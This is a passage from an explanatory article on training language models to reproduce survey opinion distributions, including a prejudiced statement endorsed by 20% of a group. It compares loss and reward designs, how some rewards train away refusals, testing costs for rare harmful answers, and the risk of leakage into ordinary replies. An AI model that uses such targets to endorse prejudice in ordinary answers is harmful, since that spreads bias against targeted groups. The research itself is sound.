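Another possibility is to charge for every harmful answer, whether or not it exceeds the target. Write p for the target share, q for the model's share, and λ for the size of the charge:

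loss = forward KL + λq

The optimum satisfies p − q = λq(1 − q), where p is the target share and q is the model's share. With λ = 9.2, a target of 20% gives a share of 2%, and a target of 5% gives about 0.5%. Unlike a cap, this keeps the more prejudiced group's share higher than the other group's, at about the same ratio. It might therefore suit a simulation that only needs to rank groups, but the levels would still be wrong.

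### Refusals

A model can also decline to answer when given the prejudiced statement. Suppose it refuses in 90% of conversations, endorses the statement in 2% and rejects it in 8%. Only 200 of the 10,000 people then see an endorsement. Among the replies that contain an answer, however, 20% endorse the statement and 80% reject it, as in the survey.

The rescaled token loss does not count refusals that begin with something other than an option letter, so it is zero for this model, and training on it neither encourages nor discourages them. A researcher who looked only at the rescaled probabilities would also miss these refusals, even if they were as frequent as in the smallest Llama 2 chat model that Wang and colleagues tested, which refused about half the time.

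The witness advantage does train refusals away. Arabi and colleagues treat every reply without a valid answer as an extra outcome with a target of zero. In this example, before the group's average is subtracted, a refusal would receive an average reward of −1.8, an endorsement +0.36 and a rejection +1.44. Endorsing the statement is therefore rewarded much more than refusing to answer. If training succeeds, the refusals disappear and the number of endorsements rises from 200 to 2,000. The rule makes sense for coin flips, where a reply without heads or tails is an error, but on a harmful question a refusal may be what a developer wants.

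Ma and colleagues use a different formula with a similar effect. A reply their program can't parse scores −0.5 for accuracy and loses the 0.1 for correct format. A valid answer that doesn't match the real respondent's scores 0 and keeps the 0.1, so it comes out 0.6 ahead before the distribution reward. If a refusal earns no distribution reward, wrongly saying that the respondent endorses a view scores higher than refusing, unless the model's recent share of endorsements in that group exceeds 80%. When a reply lacks the expected answer field, the program looks for the last valid option number anywhere in the text, so it could count a refusal that mentions "option 2" as an answer.

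Ma and colleagues remove survey respondents' refusals from the target and rescale the other answers. Suh and colleagues keep them, but how often people decline to answer a pollster isn't the same as how often an assistant should decline to endorse a prejudice. To preserve the assistant's refusals, a developer would have to set a separate target share for them. That share could be high when the prompt names no group and zero when a researcher asks for a simulation.

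A model asked to state a distribution has less reason to refuse, because it can report that 20% of people agree with a view without endorsing it. But if the reward requires percentages in a fixed format, training would still remove any refusals to give them.

A sign-only reward needs extra care when a view is very rare, because in groups of 64 replies it can raise an answer from a target of 0.1% to about 1.1%. In 10,000 conversations, that would mean about 110 endorsements of the view instead of 10.

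### What a reviewer can check

A stated distribution is easy to inspect because a reviewer can read "about 20% agree" and compare it with the survey. A single sampled reply shows very little, since an endorsement could come from a model that endorses the statement 2% or 60% of the time.

Measuring the rate takes many replies. For a rate of 2% and a standard error of half a percentage point, the required number is

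0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² = 784

If a model gives a harmful answer in 2% of 800 replies, the 95% interval still runs from about 1% to 3%. Estimating a 0.1% rate with the same relative precision takes about 16,000 replies. These counts are for one question, one group and one wording, so testing 100 questions for 20 groups at the 2% rate would take about 1.6 million replies. Smaller tests can be falsely reassuring, because a model that gives a harmful answer 3% of the time has a 5% chance of giving none in 100 calls.

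Next-token probabilities avoid this cost, but they measure the rate of endorsement only if the model answers with a letter.

A stated distribution is easy to inspect but can still cause harm. If a program samples answers from a distribution that puts 20% on the prejudiced view, users again see 2,000 endorsements. A reviewer who checks only the stated distribution also doesn't learn how the model answers when asked for its own view.

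The percentages can also contain an unnoticed stereotype. In the book ratings of Meister and colleagues, the models exaggerated how much Democrats read when the prompt only described the group. On average across five models and 235 books, 13% of simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a book and 25% were "very likely" to. Among real Democrats, the figures were 33% and 12%. The gap shrank considerably when the prompt included real percentages for similar questions.

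This comparison tested different kinds of steering, so it doesn't show whether stated percentages are more or less stereotyped than simulated answers. But an estimate that 25% of Democrats are very likely to read a book would probably not alarm anyone. A reviewer would need the survey result to see the error, and a new question may not have one.

A model can match a survey's overall result and still misrepresent the groups within the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose A, but the model reverses these figures. Its overall result of 50/50 is exactly right, while its total variation distance (TV) is 0.6 in each group. With a prejudiced statement, the same error would attribute one group's prejudice to the other, and the overall percentage would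 not reveal it. Meister and colleagues recommend checking each group separately. They decline to set a threshold for when such a system is safe to deploy, because a single number could do more harm than good.

### Real statistics or equal shares?

Choosing a target is also a problem outside opinion surveys. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models for a person in a given occupation and counted the genders and races in the replies. For gender, they trained the models towards either the real statistics for each occupation or an equal split between men and women. For race, they used only equal shares.

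Their method makes the model begin each reply with a marker, such as 0 or 1, that stands for one gender. A forward-KL loss adjusts the markers' next-token probabilities to fit the target. A second loss, based on examples of good and bad replies, teaches the model to write text that agrees with the marker.

The table gives the average error for US occupations in Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. With two genders, the error equals TV.

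| | Real statistics | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.130 | 0.306 |
| Target written in the prompt | 0.231 | 0.409 |
| Ordinary preference training | 0.177 | 0.500 |
| Markers with forward KL | 0.086 | 0.061 |

The untrained model was closer to the real statistics than to equality, but untrained models tended to exaggerate the real imbalances. Women make up 21% of US software developers but appeared in only 8% of replies before training. Ordinary preference training reduced that share to 0%. The trained model's error of 0.500 on equal shares means that it gave only one gender for each occupation. On race, even the untrained model's error was 0.319, barely below the 0.320 it would get by always naming the same race.

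The method failed when the model had to write a story about a day in someone's life. For US occupations, the same model's errors on gender after training were still 0.26 when the target was the real statistics and 0.38 when it was equal shares. Control over short answers therefore didn't extend to the characters in longer texts, where stereotypes are harder to detect and a second model had to classify each story.

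Jiang and colleagues argue that real statistics matter in applications such as medical diagnosis, but that copying them elsewhere can reinforce inequality, so they don't recommend one target for every purpose. It also matters whether the model samples from a distribution or states it. A model can write a set of stories in which half the software developers are women without misrepresenting the labour market, but if it states that half of US software developers are women, its answer is false.

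### Should harmful views be in the target?

Sorensen and colleagues define a distributionally pluralistic model as one that gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. They recognise that such a model often repeats harmful views if those views are common. They suggest limiting the model to a "window of reasonableness", and say developers may want to rule out some views, such as hate speech, when users steer a model.

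Their definition of a reasonable answer makes the 20% case difficult. An answer can qualify if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it, though a developer can add restrictions for safety. One person in five is arguably a significant swath, so the prejudiced statement might fall inside the window on popularity alone, and somebody would have to exclude it because of its content.

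*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) goes further and says that a model shouldn't mirror the population on highly contested or sensitive issues, even though the paper proposes a way to represent different preferences. It says a neutral answer is often safer, or a refusal if necessary, but notes that apparently neutral answers can contain a hidden slant. In the 20% case, this position would keep the statement out of the model's ordinary answers, but it doesn't settle what a simulation or a report should contain.

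A common objection to excluding any views is that it lets the developer decide which opinions count. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that pluralistic methods still define which views are "in bounds". *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that including every view in proportion isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose whether to match global users, a local community, experts or marginalised groups, and the percentages don't show the social processes that produced them. If a prejudiced statement attacks a minority that makes up 3% of the population, members of that minority have very little influence on a proportional target.

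In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) make the developer's choice explicit by setting a "pluralism target", the share of replies that should express each perspective. They then train the model to earn as much reward as it can while staying close to those shares. Because the developer sets the target separately from the reward, the target can differ from public opinion. This at least lets others see and dispute the shares, though it doesn't settle who should choose them.

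Much of this disagreement concerns a model's ordinary answers. There is a good case for excluding the prejudiced statement from these, because a person who asks for advice hasn't asked what a random member of the public thinks. The case is much weaker for a labelled simulation and weakest for a stated distribution, where omitting prejudiced views makes a factual answer false. Accurate reports could still do some harm if, for example, people find a prejudice more acceptable after learning how many others share it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls for experiments on how pluralistic models affect opinions and marginalisation.

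### Can the training leak into ordinary answers?

Using the full 20% for simulations is safer if the model expresses the prejudice only when a prompt names the group. No published study seems to have tested this directly by training a model on survey shares with a group named in every prompt, then asking the same harmful questions without naming one. Several related experiments suggest that the prejudice could carry over to prompts that name no group.

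Dierking and colleagues trained models on everyday decisions in which values conflict, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group, with each training run favouring one side. The models then preferred that side in ordinary prompts, including questions about work and family, topics the training had left out. They also did so when answering in their own words, although the training had used only multiple-choice questions.

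Jo's training on answer letters, by contrast, had no discernible effect on open-ended replies, but that experiment used a much smaller model and trained it on survey shares, which contain several views. Neither experiment tests leakage from group prompts, because neither named a group in its training prompts.

Training a model on one subject can also change its opinions on others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that models trained on left-coded data about the economy or music gave substantially different answers to OpinionQA questions on gun policy, family and sexual harassment. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model initially put over 95% of its probability on one value in eight of nine political questions. Training it to prefer either coastal or southern sports teams spread its answers over more values.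 The two trained models had similar distributions, so the training may have made the model's answers more varied in general rather than taught it a region's politics. Even so, the wider spread could make a harmful answer more likely when the original model almost never gave it.

Leakage can also work in the other direction, when training a model against a view in its ordinary answers makes it worse at simulating people who hold that view. Dierking and colleagues found that as training continued, their models became less able to take the opposite side when prompted. In most failures, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed that side. Extra training on identifying it restored much of the ability and mostly preserved the models' ordinary answers. This suggests that a model could reject a prejudice by default and still simulate a prejudiced respondent, but all the questions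 had two reasonable answers, so the result may not hold for prejudice.

A researcher could test directly for leakage by asking each harmful question without naming a group, before and after training on group prompts. This would take fairly few replies. At a rate of about 2%, 784 replies each time, or 1,568 per question, would be enough to detect a rise of two points or more.
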